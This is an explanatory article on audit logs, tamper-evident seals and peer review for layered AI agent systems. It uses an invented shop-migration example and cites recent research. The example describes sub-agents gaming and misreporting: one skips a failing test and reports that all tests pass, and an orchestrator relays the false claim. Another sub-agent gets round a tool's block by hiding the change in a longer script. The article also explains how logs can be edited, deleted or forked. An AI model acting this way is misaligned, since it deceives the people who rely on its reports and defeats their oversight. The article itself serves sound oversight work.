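# Independent audit logs and peer review of sub-agents in layered AI agent systems

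## Layered agent systems and the problem of the orchestrator's own report

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads a task, requests an action such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a layered agent system, several agents share one task. The orchestrator (sometimes called the controller or lead agent) splits the task and hands the parts to sub-agents, which may start sub-agents of their own. The harness is an ordinary program that sends each model its text, carries out the actions the model requests (its tool calls) and usually writes the trace, the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and results. When the work is over, the orchestrator reports to the human who set the task.

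Developers build systems this way because a single model can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, and because several agents can work in parallel. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent with sub-agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. But the human at the top reads one message, from an agent that did little of the work. Two ways to check that message are independent audit logs, which are records the orchestrator does not control, and peer review, in which another agent that did not do the work examines it.

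### One task, from request to report

In an invented example, an online shop wants to move its customer database to a new system. An engineer gives the job to an orchestrator and requires every test to pass before the shop switches over. The orchestrator starts three sub-agents. The schema sub-agent writes the table definitions for the new system, the copy sub-agent moves the records, and the test sub-agent adapts the shop's queries and runs its 212 tests.

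One test, which compares refund totals before and after the move, fails because the totals don't match. The test sub-agent edits the test file so that the suite skips this test, reruns the suite with no failures, and reports that all tests pass. The orchestrator tells the engineer that the migration is complete and all tests pass, so she switches the shop over.

An orchestrator can miss problems in a sub-agent's work because little information passes between them. *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes what each one receives. The orchestrator sends the sub-agent only a prompt. The sub-agent also starts with its own standing instructions, its tools and usually a project file, but it doesn't see the orchestrator's conversation or earlier results unless the developer or the model chooses to copy the whole conversation. The sub-agent's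 tool calls and their results stay in its own session. Only its final message returns to the orchestrator, which may summarise that message again for the user. By default, this process can repeat through three layers of sub-agents.

The test sub-agent's trace records the edit to the test file. The harness keeps this trace in a separate file, which neither the orchestrator nor the engineer has opened.

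### What the hand-offs lose

Some information is lost when the orchestrator delegates work, before any sub-agent has done anything wrong. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build and improve AI agents, traced failures in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%) to details that the orchestrator had but never passed to the sub-agent writing the code. The true rate is probably higher, because a detail that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code counted as the sub-agent's mistake. The loss was concentrated in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds averaged a score of 0.18, against 0.44 for the rest. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), which evaluated 27 models on writing prompts for sub-agents, describes prompts that look clean but lack the background a sub-agent needs to do or judge the work. In the migration, an orchestrator could easily leave out the requirement that every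 test must pass before the switch. A test sub-agent that then skips a test has not broken any instruction it received, which matters when assigning blame.

Findings can also weaken when one agent summarises them for the next. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave a reviewing agent tasks with a built-in blocker, such as a rule that a document may not be sent out before a security review. After the reviewer correctly identified the blocker, a generator turned the review into a hand-off note, and an executor chose an action from the note without seeing the full policy. Light summaries weakened the blocker in 25.0% of runs, though no executor took a forbidden action. Ordinary hand-off notes weakened it in every run, and executors chose the forbidden action in 54.2% of runs. The notes often still mentioned the missing approval but presented it as a formality.

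These rates come from synthetic tasks in which the executor treated the note as authoritative by default, so they are a poor guide to how often deployed systems fail. But the tasks do isolate the cause. When Sun and colleagues restored the full blocker to a set of damaged notes, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

A partial remedy is for sub-agents' work to bypass the orchestrator. Anthropic recommends that sub-agents save code, reports and similar outputs in an external store and pass back only a reference, to limit what it calls the "game of telephone". The engineer would then receive the actual test file, but she would still have to open it and notice the skip.

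A report can also be false before anyone shortens it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work behind them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success, as in the example of the test sub-agent's "all tests pass".

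### Three ways for the final report to be wrong

In the migration example, the sub-agent makes a mistake and the orchestrator does not notice. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, quote the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Sometimes the system's design makes this more likely. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) sketches an orchestration program that treats a session as complete because the agent said it was. The sketch is a conceptual illustration without measurements, but people who build these systems are familiar with the problem. The translation system in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) receives only the status its worker agent reports, so its designers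 listed "false completion" as a distinct fault type and send each claim of completion to a separate validator.

An unnoticed error also spreads to other agents. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), a small study of ten claimed fixes in a live multi-agent system, warns that an agent that reads a false claim of success may drop its own precautions. For example, if the copy sub-agent reads that all tests pass, it may delete the backup.

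In another version of the story, the test sub-agent honestly reports that 211 tests pass and that it skipped one because the refund totals differ. The orchestrator still writes "all tests pass." Inspecting only the sub-agent's conduct would miss the orchestrator's misreport.

Smyth and colleagues measured how often final reports go wrong in roughly this way. They asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the model's working memory, and checked from the recorded tool calls which files the agents had opened. One distinctive line was enough to count a file as opened. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. In a further experiment, requiring the agents to delegate raised coverage, but a large majority of the remaining incomplete reviews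 were still misleading. Because the researchers pooled the files opened by the main agent and its sub-agents, their figures show that the final report was wrong but not which layer first made the false claim.

In the remaining variant, the orchestrator opens the test file, finds the skip with a comment that the test is obsolete after the migration, and agrees. Both agents are now wrong in the same way. This is a shared error, a mistake that several agents make because they have a model, training data or information in common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives a reason to take shared errors seriously. In a suite of tasks set in simulated personal apps, agents read data, changed nothing and claimed to have finished. Language models acting as judges took the longer, more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, so they were misled by the same features that made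 the work look finished to a reader.

The engineer cannot settle the matter in any of these situations by asking the orchestrator whether all the tests really passed. If the orchestrator never noticed the error, it has only the sub-agent's final message to repeat. If the orchestrator misreported, she is asking the party whose account is in doubt. If both agents share the error, the orchestrator can recheck its reasoning and reach the same wrong conclusion. In each case she gets the same confident yes that she would get if the tests had passed.

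Asking an agent about its work evidently does help sometimes, since the admitted errors that Yang and colleagues collected exist because users challenged agents and the agents backed down. But in the paper's opening example, an agent claimed to have repaired a database and re-examined its code only after the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The user had evidence from outside the conversation. And because the collection contains only admissions, it cannot show how often agents stood by false claims. An orchestrator can do more than answer from memory, because Anthropic's software lets it resume a sub-agent, with its full history, and question it. That may well reveal the skipped test, but the engineer still hears about it only if the orchestrator tells her.

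### What makes a check independent

A check on the orchestrator is independent if the orchestrator cannot alter the evidence, choose or instruct the reviewer, or suppress the finding. All three conditions must hold. The finding needs its own route to a human because even a careful reviewer with a perfect log achieves little if the orchestrator can summarise the verdict.

An orchestrator can start its own reviewer. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a code reviewer that can read and search files but cannot change them. This arrangement has merits, because the reviewer starts without seeing the orchestrator's reasoning and the developer has written its standing instructions. But the orchestrator normally decides whether to call the reviewer, writes its prompt, and receives its verdict. A prompt to check the new table definitions, for example, would steer the reviewer away from the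 test file without containing a false statement. The reviewer also reads the working files as the orchestrator left them.

Developers can fix some of this. A user can make sure the reviewer runs by naming it in the request, and the surrounding application can capture the reviewer's messages directly instead of relying on the orchestrator's summary. But the orchestrator still writes the reviewer's prompt, so the check is useful but not fully independent. It would be much closer to independent if the harness started the reviewer with a fixed instruction and gave it a copy of the evidence that the orchestrator could not access.

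The other borderline case is a log in a folder the orchestrator can write to. Suppose the harness accurately records everything the test sub-agent did but saves the file in the project directory, where the orchestrator can also run commands. This log fails the condition on evidence even though the harness wrote it, because the orchestrator could delete the entry about the skipped test, or remove the whole file during a clean-up without any bad intent. Storing the log where the orchestrator has no write access solves this problem.

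A seal (a hash chain or signature that reveals later changes) is a limited remedy when the harness computes it. According to *Hearsay* (2026), such a seal shows only that the record hasn't changed since the harness wrote it, so it doesn't help with entries that were already missing. *Hearsay* audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that thirteen keep nothing an outsider can check.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) reach a similar view of self-kept records in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF that is still a work in progress. They allow each agent to run its own audit store, but note that this places more trust in the agent's operator than an external store would. Where the agent's host process also does the recording, they call for an independent recorder or for registration in an outside log that nobody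 can rewrite. They also acknowledge that their design does not solve collusion by an operator who controls every role. The definition of independence used here has the same limitation, because its conditions concern only the orchestrator. A company could meet all of them for its own orchestrator and still require its customers to trust the company's own account.

### Logging, monitoring and auditing

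People often use "logging", "monitoring" and "auditing" interchangeably, which causes trouble because a system can have one without the others. Logging means recording events as they happen, without judging them. Monitoring means examining events during the run and possibly stepping in. Auditing means using the records afterwards to reconstruct what happened, compare it with what the human asked for and allowed, and work out who was responsible. Kühlewind and Birkholz limit their proposal to auditing in this sense and leave enforcement during the run out of scope.

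In the migration, the log records that the test sub-agent changed the test file at a certain time. A monitor with a rule against editing tests without approval could block that change before the test suite passes. An auditor, called in after customers complain about their refunds, can find the edit, read the prompt the orchestrator sent and the message it got back, and determine whether the error went unnoticed or was misreported.

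Neither monitoring nor auditing can replace the other. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that mechanisms working during a run can observe live actions and create protected evidence of them, but only within the software they run in. An auditor working afterwards can combine surviving evidence from several systems, but is too late to prevent harm such as the 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Smyth and colleagues cite. The auditor also cannot recover evidence that nobody captured. Nian and colleagues argue that compliance with a machine-checkable rule is undecidable if the record lacks a field the rule depends on, however many other events the log contains. If the shop allows tests to be skipped with an engineer's approval, but the log has no field for approvals, a complete list of the test sub-agent's commands will not show whether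 it broke the rule.

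## What a record of sub-agent actions must contain

Suppose the refund totals in the shop's migration differ because the schema sub-agent changed the refund column from exact decimals to whole numbers. Its first command failed because the migration tool blocks unapproved changes to finished tables. The sub-agent then put the same change into a longer script, which succeeded. An auditor working weeks later who trusts neither agent's account needs the following fields to reconstruct that action.

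| Field | Entry for the refund column | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The schema sub-agent, and which run of it | Several agents may share one database account |
| Delegator | The orchestrator, acting for the engineer | To trace the action back to a person |
| Authority in force | May create tables, may not alter finished ones without approval | Permissions can change during a run |
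| Inputs | The orchestrator's prompt and the old table definitions | To separate a bad instruction from a bad decision |
| Tool arguments | The full text of the script | "Ran a script" does not reveal the column change |
| Result | The database's confirmation that the column changed | An attempted change may have had no effect |
| Retries | A second attempt, linked to the first | On its own, the second attempt looks routine |
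| Refusals | The blocked command and the reason for the block | To establish that the sub-agent had run into the rule |
| Approvals | Who approved which change, and when | To decide whether the change was allowed |

Each entry also needs a timestamp. Retries and refusals are the easiest entries to lose, since a log of only successful calls would omit them. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which an agent sends an email after a policy check blocks the first version. If the log omits the block, an auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the policy.

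### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor must state in a verdict: what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with a given rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so the paper defines five dimensions, each with two metrics.

Action recoverability concerns the actions that matter for policy, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations. The action coverage rate is the share of these actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that are recorded for the actions that do appear. If the schema sub-agent sent ten commands and the log lists each as "database call" with a time, coverage is 100%. But if an auditor also needs each command and its result, fidelity is only 50%, because the log contains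 two of the four necessary fields.

Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run, including retries, fallbacks and hand-offs between agents. One metric is the share of phases the auditor can identify from the record, and the other, gap burden, is the total length of the missing phases. The paper includes both because a record that covers 90% of phases could be missing a single step or a thousand. It also acknowledges that an auditor who finds no approval phase can't tell whether the approval never happened or the log left it out, unless the system marks when each phase begins and ends.

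Policy checkability measures the share of rules for which an auditor can tell from the record whether they were followed, and how long a violation takes to appear there. It covers only rules that a machine can check. This excludes, for example, a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because applying it requires judgement about meaning.

Responsibility attribution follows the chain from the agent that acted back to the person who started the job. For the refund column, the chain runs from the schema sub-agent to the orchestrator to the engineer. Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain the auditor can recover, and chain depth is the average number of links recovered. If a log identifies only the sub-agent, the auditor recovers one link of three, which adds nothing to completeness. Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run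 and was built by some of the same researchers, records the full arguments, the output and its own decision. But it identifies only the immediate executor and session, so in a layered system its records leave out the orchestrator.

The last dimension, evidence integrity, rates a record's protection against tampering on a four-step scale, from none to digital signatures, and measures how long verification takes. The other four dimensions depend on it because an altered record can still score well on all of them.

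A system counts as auditable when it meets the thresholds its operator chooses for seven of the ten metrics. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set these thresholds, so an operator can currently call almost any log sufficient. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a score. Nian and colleagues also haven't yet used it for a complete audit of a deployed system.

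### How one missing field can block a verdict

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if any field it depends on is missing from the records of all the steps in the run that could help to decide it. The auditor can then conclude neither that the system complied nor that it broke the rule, because a decision requires every field the rule depends on to appear somewhere in those records. They concede that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule.

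To apply the rule that a schema change needs prior approval, the auditor has to know what changed and when, and who approved the change and when. Suppose the shop's log lists every database command with its time and result, but the engineer gives her approvals in a chat tool that the log doesn't cover. The auditor then can't tell whether the refund column change followed the rule, and having 50,000 such log entries instead of 5,000 wouldn't help.

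A field that says only "approved" isn't enough, because the engineer might have approved the change that evening, after it was made. If the log also gives the time of approval but not what she approved, the auditor may learn that she approved something at 10:02, four hours before the refund column changed, but that approval could have been for the original table definitions. The auditor can reach a verdict only if the log ties each approval to a particular change.

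If the log has an approval field and it is empty for the refund column, the sub-agent broke the rule requiring approval, provided that the log would have recorded any approval given. A log without an approval field is no evidence either way.

The proposition sets a minimum requirement, because it applies only when a field is missing from every entry. A log that records approvals for nine of ten schema changes meets that requirement, but the auditor still can't judge the tenth change.

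Existing logs tend to lack approvals and times. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent traces through an automatic rule checker. The traces rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checker caught most attack sequences, but it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because those fields were missing.

### A survey of six projects, and recovery without logs

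Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, as evidence that public agent software is not ready for audits. The scan used Agent Audit, which some of the same researchers built and which inspects source code without running it. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model.

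This is weak evidence about logs. The tool looked for security holes, and a program can have a dangerous tool function and still record every call to it in full. The researchers reasonably argue that records can't be trusted without security, but that argument doesn't show how many of the six projects record approvals or delegators. They call the count a lower bound, which is hard to accept because it may include false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned another project, the assistant OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, automatic triage marked 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives.

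Their more informative work, on missing logs, tests a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides a signature in the text that agents write. While an agent generates text, the software slightly shifts the probabilities of its next words in a pattern tied to a secret key. If only the final text survives, an auditor who holds the keys moves a window along it, scores each stretch against the agents' patterns, and looks for the points where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

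The researchers tested this with four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match, and it recovered the order of the segments with a similarity of 0.912 to 0.949. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.51% to 24.45%, though the comparison methods reached at most 4.17%.

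An auditor could use embedded signatures to support other evidence, but they can't replace a log. The method works only if the operator embedded the signatures before anything went wrong, and it identifies who wrote a passage, not who ordered an action. If the orchestrator copied the test sub-agent's "all tests pass" word for word into a long report, the sub-agent's signature might survive. If it rephrased the claim, the words would presumably carry the orchestrator's signature instead. Nian and colleagues accept that the method cannot check rules or repair altered records.

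### Joining the records of several parties

The example so far involves one company with one log, but delegation chains often cross company boundaries, and then no single party sees the whole run. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

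In the draft, the user's system records prompts and approvals, agents record their actions and delegations, and services such as databases record the requests they receive. The service records are the most valuable for checking an orchestrator, because they describe the request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". The shop's database would log the change to the refund column even if the schema sub-agent never reported it.

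The draft proposes four types of record:

- An interaction record holds conversation, including the engineer's original request and any refusal.
- An action record names the agent, the person it acts for, the operation, its target, and the permissions in force with their expiry time.
- A delegation record names the agent that handed over authority and the one that received it, with the scope and limits of that authority.
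- An authorization transition record holds the permissions before and after a change, what triggered the change, and who made it. By reading these in order, an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

A shared audit context links the records. It contains a trace identifier that stays the same for the whole job, a parent identifier that points to the preceding event, and a list of the parties in the delegation chain so far. Each request carries the context, either in web request headers or in the access token the agent presents to a service. An auditor starting from the refund column would follow the parent identifiers from the database command to the orchestrator's delegation, and from there to the engineer's request. The field names are still placeholders, and several specifications the design needs don't exist yet.

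The draft has no central component to match records, so the links exist only if every party passes the context on. It sets out no fallback for a party that fails to do so. Suppose the schema sub-agent calls the database without the trace identifier. The database still records the change and the credential the sub-agent used, and the orchestrator's delegation record still exists, but nothing links the two. The auditor has to match them by time and agent identity, which may work for a single migration but becomes guesswork if the sub-agent is serving several jobs at once. Services further down the chain also lose the link, because they can pass on only what they received. In the terms of Nian and colleagues, action coverage stays high while attribution completeness falls.

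This matters more because the draft treats agents as untrusted yet relies on them to pass the context on unmodified. Putting the context in a signed access token reduces the problem, since an agent can't edit the token without invalidating the signature, but an agent could still present a token from a different job.

A company sometimes breaks the chain on purpose, because the context reveals to outsiders who took part in a job and roughly how large it was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that the company could replace the chain at its border with an opaque identifier and keep the key in its own store. An auditor can then follow the trail only with that company's cooperation. The draft offers no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened.

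### Recording what moves inside the harness

Even a complete set of these records can miss the origin of a failure, because some failures begin before any agent calls a tool or service. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish four stores that the harness moves information between. The working context is the text the model currently sees, and the session history is the full transcript of the run. Persistent memory holds notes that outlast the run, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files or a database.

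One proposal is to keep a record for each of eight kinds of transfer. Tool results and web pages enter the context (observation), as do instructions and stored memories (context assembly). The harness shortens old context into a summary (compaction), saves notes to memory (memory write) and merges them (consolidation). The agent changes the environment (action), the harness restores an earlier state (rollback), and an agent hands a task to a sub-agent (delegation). A transfer can go wrong by letting in unchecked content, by losing something in a rewrite, or by restoring only part of an earlier state.

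Compaction, in which the harness summarises a long conversation, can remove users' constraints before the orchestrator delegates work. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. In the migration, the harness might drop the requirement that every test must pass, and the orchestrator would then brief the test sub-agent without it. A log of tool calls would contain the edit to the test file but not the lost requirement.

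All eight records share one format. Each holds the type of transfer, the time, the responsible person or component, and the authority in force. It also identifies the inputs and outputs, labels where their content came from and how far to trust it, and lists any checks and their results. Long texts stay in a separate store, and the record holds only a pointer to the text and a fingerprint of it.

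A less obvious field is a count of how many times agents have used each approval. An agent may repeat an approved action after a crash or a retry. If an engineer approved one schema change and the log contains two, the count shows the repeat.

The delegation record holds the task, inputs and permissions that the orchestrator passed to the sub-agent, and the result that the sub-agent returned. The harness can use this record to check, without a model, that a sub-agent never receives more permissions than the orchestrator has. An auditor could also use it to see whether the test sub-agent ever received the requirement that every test must pass.

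Shah and Kathrotia built a working version and tested it on 240 multi-step runs, half clean and half with a planted fault. There were six kinds of fault, including dropped constraints, reused approvals and sub-agents with excessive permissions. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. A format modelled on the lifecycle records of OpenTelemetry, a common monitoring standard, revealed 23.3% and raised false alarms on 35.0% of the clean runs. The full transfer records revealed 98.3% with no false alarms, and usually showed which step was faulty.

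The size of the gap is partly due to the test, in which the researchers planted the kinds of fault their fields are meant to catch and compared their records with logs that lack those fields. The result supports the claim that a log of tool calls alone records too little, but it doesn't predict a detection rate for live systems, which the researchers leave to future work. Their design also assumes that nobody has tampered with the harness, and they acknowledge that an agent could still act through a channel the harness doesn't log.

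### What EU law requires

The logging requirements in the European Union's AI Act are much less specific than any of these proposals and apply only to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The shop's database migration would probably not count as high-risk.

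The European Commission's *Article 12*, as worded before the July 2026 amendment, requires that such systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a fixed list of minimum contents: the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

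Article 12 doesn't mention delegators, tool arguments or approvals, so whether a layered system must log them depends on how a provider or regulator reads "relevant". A log could plausibly satisfy the article without showing whether a sub-agent followed a rule requiring prior approval.

Two further articles set out how long companies must keep the logs. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, as the text of Article 26(6) reproduced by activemind.legal states for deployers. If an orchestrator hands work to another company's sub-agent,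 the orchestrator's deployer may therefore have no duty to keep the sub-agent's logs. If a dispute starts after seven months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the logs, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer storage.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

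## Tamper-evident logs and the witnesses who check them

Logs that a company has kept for years are still poor evidence if somebody could have edited them. A seal makes edits visible but can't prevent them, and it does little good unless somebody other than the log's owner checks it.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches it. In a hash chain, the logging program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Three entries from the shop's migration would look like this, where H is the hash function and h₀ is an agreed starting value:

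| Entry | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The migration tool blocks the schema sub-agent's change to the refund column | h₁ = H(h₀, entry 1) |
| 2 | The schema sub-agent's script changes the refund column | h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2) |
| 3 | The test sub-agent edits the test file to skip the refund test | h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3) |

If someone rewrites entry 1 to hide the blocked command, an auditor who recomputes h₁ will get a value that differs from the stored one. If the forger also replaces the stored h₁, h₂ no longer matches, because the program computed it from the old h₁. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every fingerprint up to the end of the log. Removing entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 breaks the chain in the same way.

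The end of the chain has no such protection. If someone deletes entry 3, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across company boundaries, includes a short test. Checking the log revealed changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments, but not the deletion of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

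An administrator with full access can also recompute the whole chain from h₁. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, an auditor can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the log with a copy of its latest fingerprint stored elsewhere.

### What signatures, Merkle trees and outside timestamps add

A digital signature ties a record to whoever signed it. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the logging program signs every fingerprint, an administrator who doesn't have the private key can no longer recompute the chain with valid signatures. Nian and colleagues give signed records the top grade on their integrity scale, but anyone who holds the key can still rewrite the log and sign it again, including a company that signs its own log.

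A Merkle tree lets an outsider check one entry without seeing the rest. The program computes a fingerprint for each entry in a batch, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing with the results until one fingerprint, called the root, is left. To check entry 3 in a batch of four, an auditor who has the root needs only two more values: the fingerprint of entry 4 and the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. A batch of 100 requires seven. The shop could therefore prove to a customer when the refund column changed, without disclosing the other entries.

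To get an outside timestamp, the operator sends the latest fingerprint or root to a party it doesn't control, which stores the value with the time. After that, the operator can't alter older entries without contradicting the stored copy. It also can't show one history to a customer and another to a regulator. The contents of the log stay private because only a fingerprint leaves the company.

The outside party can be a timestamping authority, a transparency log (a public list from which nobody can remove entries) or a public blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares these options. Timestamping authorities and transparency logs are cheap, but the parties to a dispute must have agreed beforehand to trust a particular one. A blockchain needs no such agreement, which is useful when two companies that never chose an arbiter disagree about what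 an agent was allowed to do. For audits inside one company, the researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

A company may also have to delete personal data from a log that it has promised never to change. *aiAuthZ* handles this by computing the chain over fingerprints of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. After the operator erases the content, an auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision was made and what the outcome was.

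None of the layers a company adds makes a log entry true. *Hearsay* had a harness write false records, and the harness's own hash chain verified on all 28.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines hash chains, Merkle trees and blockchain timestamps, and measured what each layer adds. The recorder sits between an agent and its tools. For every action, it stores most of the fields described earlier, such as policy checks, approvals, results and the delegation behind the action. It also stores the sources the agent consulted and the software versions involved, and it records the tool call the model proposed separately from the command that ran.

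The researchers leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it.

The recorder chains these entries and closes a batch after every 100. It then hashes the batch's Merkle root M_t with the previous batch's result R_{t−1} to get R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}), where ‖ joins the two values. Only the 32-byte R_t and a pointer to the previous value go onto the blockchain. If someone deletes an entire batch, the next recorded value no longer matches the one recomputed from the remaining batches.

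When the operator turns on encryption, each entry's full content is stored separately and encrypted with its own key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can't derive the others. This restriction holds only while the operator cooperates voluntarily, because a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read every entry in it.

The researchers tested the seals against an attacker who takes over the machine partway through a run. The attacker can edit, delete or reorder existing entries, or fork the log by writing a second history with the same beginning as the real one. They tried each attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, including the last two.

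| Attack | No seal | Hash chain | Hash chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the final entry, which has no later entry to reveal the change. The Merkle tree caught these changes too because the batch's root already covered the final entry. Forks could not be detected without an outside timestamp because each version of the history is valid on its own.

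These rates follow almost directly from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the program implements it correctly. The test log's 10,000 entries also divide evenly into batches of 100, so every entry belonged to a finished batch. In a live run, the newest entries are unprotected until the recorder closes their batch and publishes its root, which gives an attacker up to 100 seconds at one action per second.

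Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge two larger gaps. First, an attacker who takes over the machine can write new false entries, and the recorder will seal them like any others. Second, the recorder covers only actions that pass through it. If the schema sub-agent reached the database by another route, the log would pass every check but lack the change to the refund column. The researchers suggest running the recorder on trusted hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running, but they haven't built this.

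The structured entries were useful regardless of the seals. In a staged incident, a text search for policy checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup by field returned only that one. The researchers planted the incident and chose the queries, and a commercial logging product would presumably beat a plain text search, so the size of the difference means little.

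### How much time and storage sealing takes

The complete recorder took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) per entry. Plain logging without seals took 20, so the seals and the richer format together added about 27, although the paper describes the full 48 as added latency. Roughly one entry in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the program had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction, which a live system could do in the background. When the researchers replayed 38 actions from real coding sessions, the recorder added about 14 microseconds per action.

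Each entry grew from 272 to 512 bytes, so a log of 100,000 actions takes up about 51 megabytes. Most of the increase came from the additional fields, and only 36 bytes came from the seals. At the fees the researchers assumed, timestamping all the actions would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

Nian and colleagues report a much higher figure, a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call over 1,000 calls, with 1% of calls taking more than 23.1 milliseconds. But this figure covers everything that Aegis, their checking program, does before a tool call runs, including a network round trip, a scan of the arguments for signs of an attack, and a decision about whether to allow the call. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds similar checks into an operating system's kernel, reports a separate time of less than a microsecond for the sealed log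 entry. In *ATI*, all the checks on a request with one tool call take about 174 microseconds, most of it spent verifying signatures.

| System | What the figure covers | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | Writing one hash-chained log entry | 0.73 microseconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording and sealing one action | 48 microseconds |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All identity, permission and log checks on one request | 174 microseconds |
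| Nian and colleagues | The entire check before a tool call, with network round trip | 8.3 milliseconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and do different amounts of work, so the table only supports order-of-magnitude comparisons. Nian and colleagues put a typical model call at 1 to 30 seconds. Even their median time is less than 1% of a 1-second call, so speed is not a good reason to leave an agent's log unsealed.

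### How PeerReview's witnesses check a log

In a layered system, someone other than the orchestrator should verify the seals on the logs. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe how the members of a network can check each other without a central authority. They designed the system for computers run by different organisations, such as file servers or a shared email service, and call each computer a node. A node is correct if it follows the agreed program and faulty if it departs from it for any reason, including a bug, a break-in or a dishonest operator.

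In PeerReview, each node has a small set of witnesses, usually other nodes, which fetch its log and check it mechanically. Despite the system's name, witnesses don't judge the quality of the node's work. In the migration, the orchestrator and each of the three sub-agents can count as a node, together with the software that runs it.

Every node starts by logging each message it sends or receives. The fingerprint of entry k is

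hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)),

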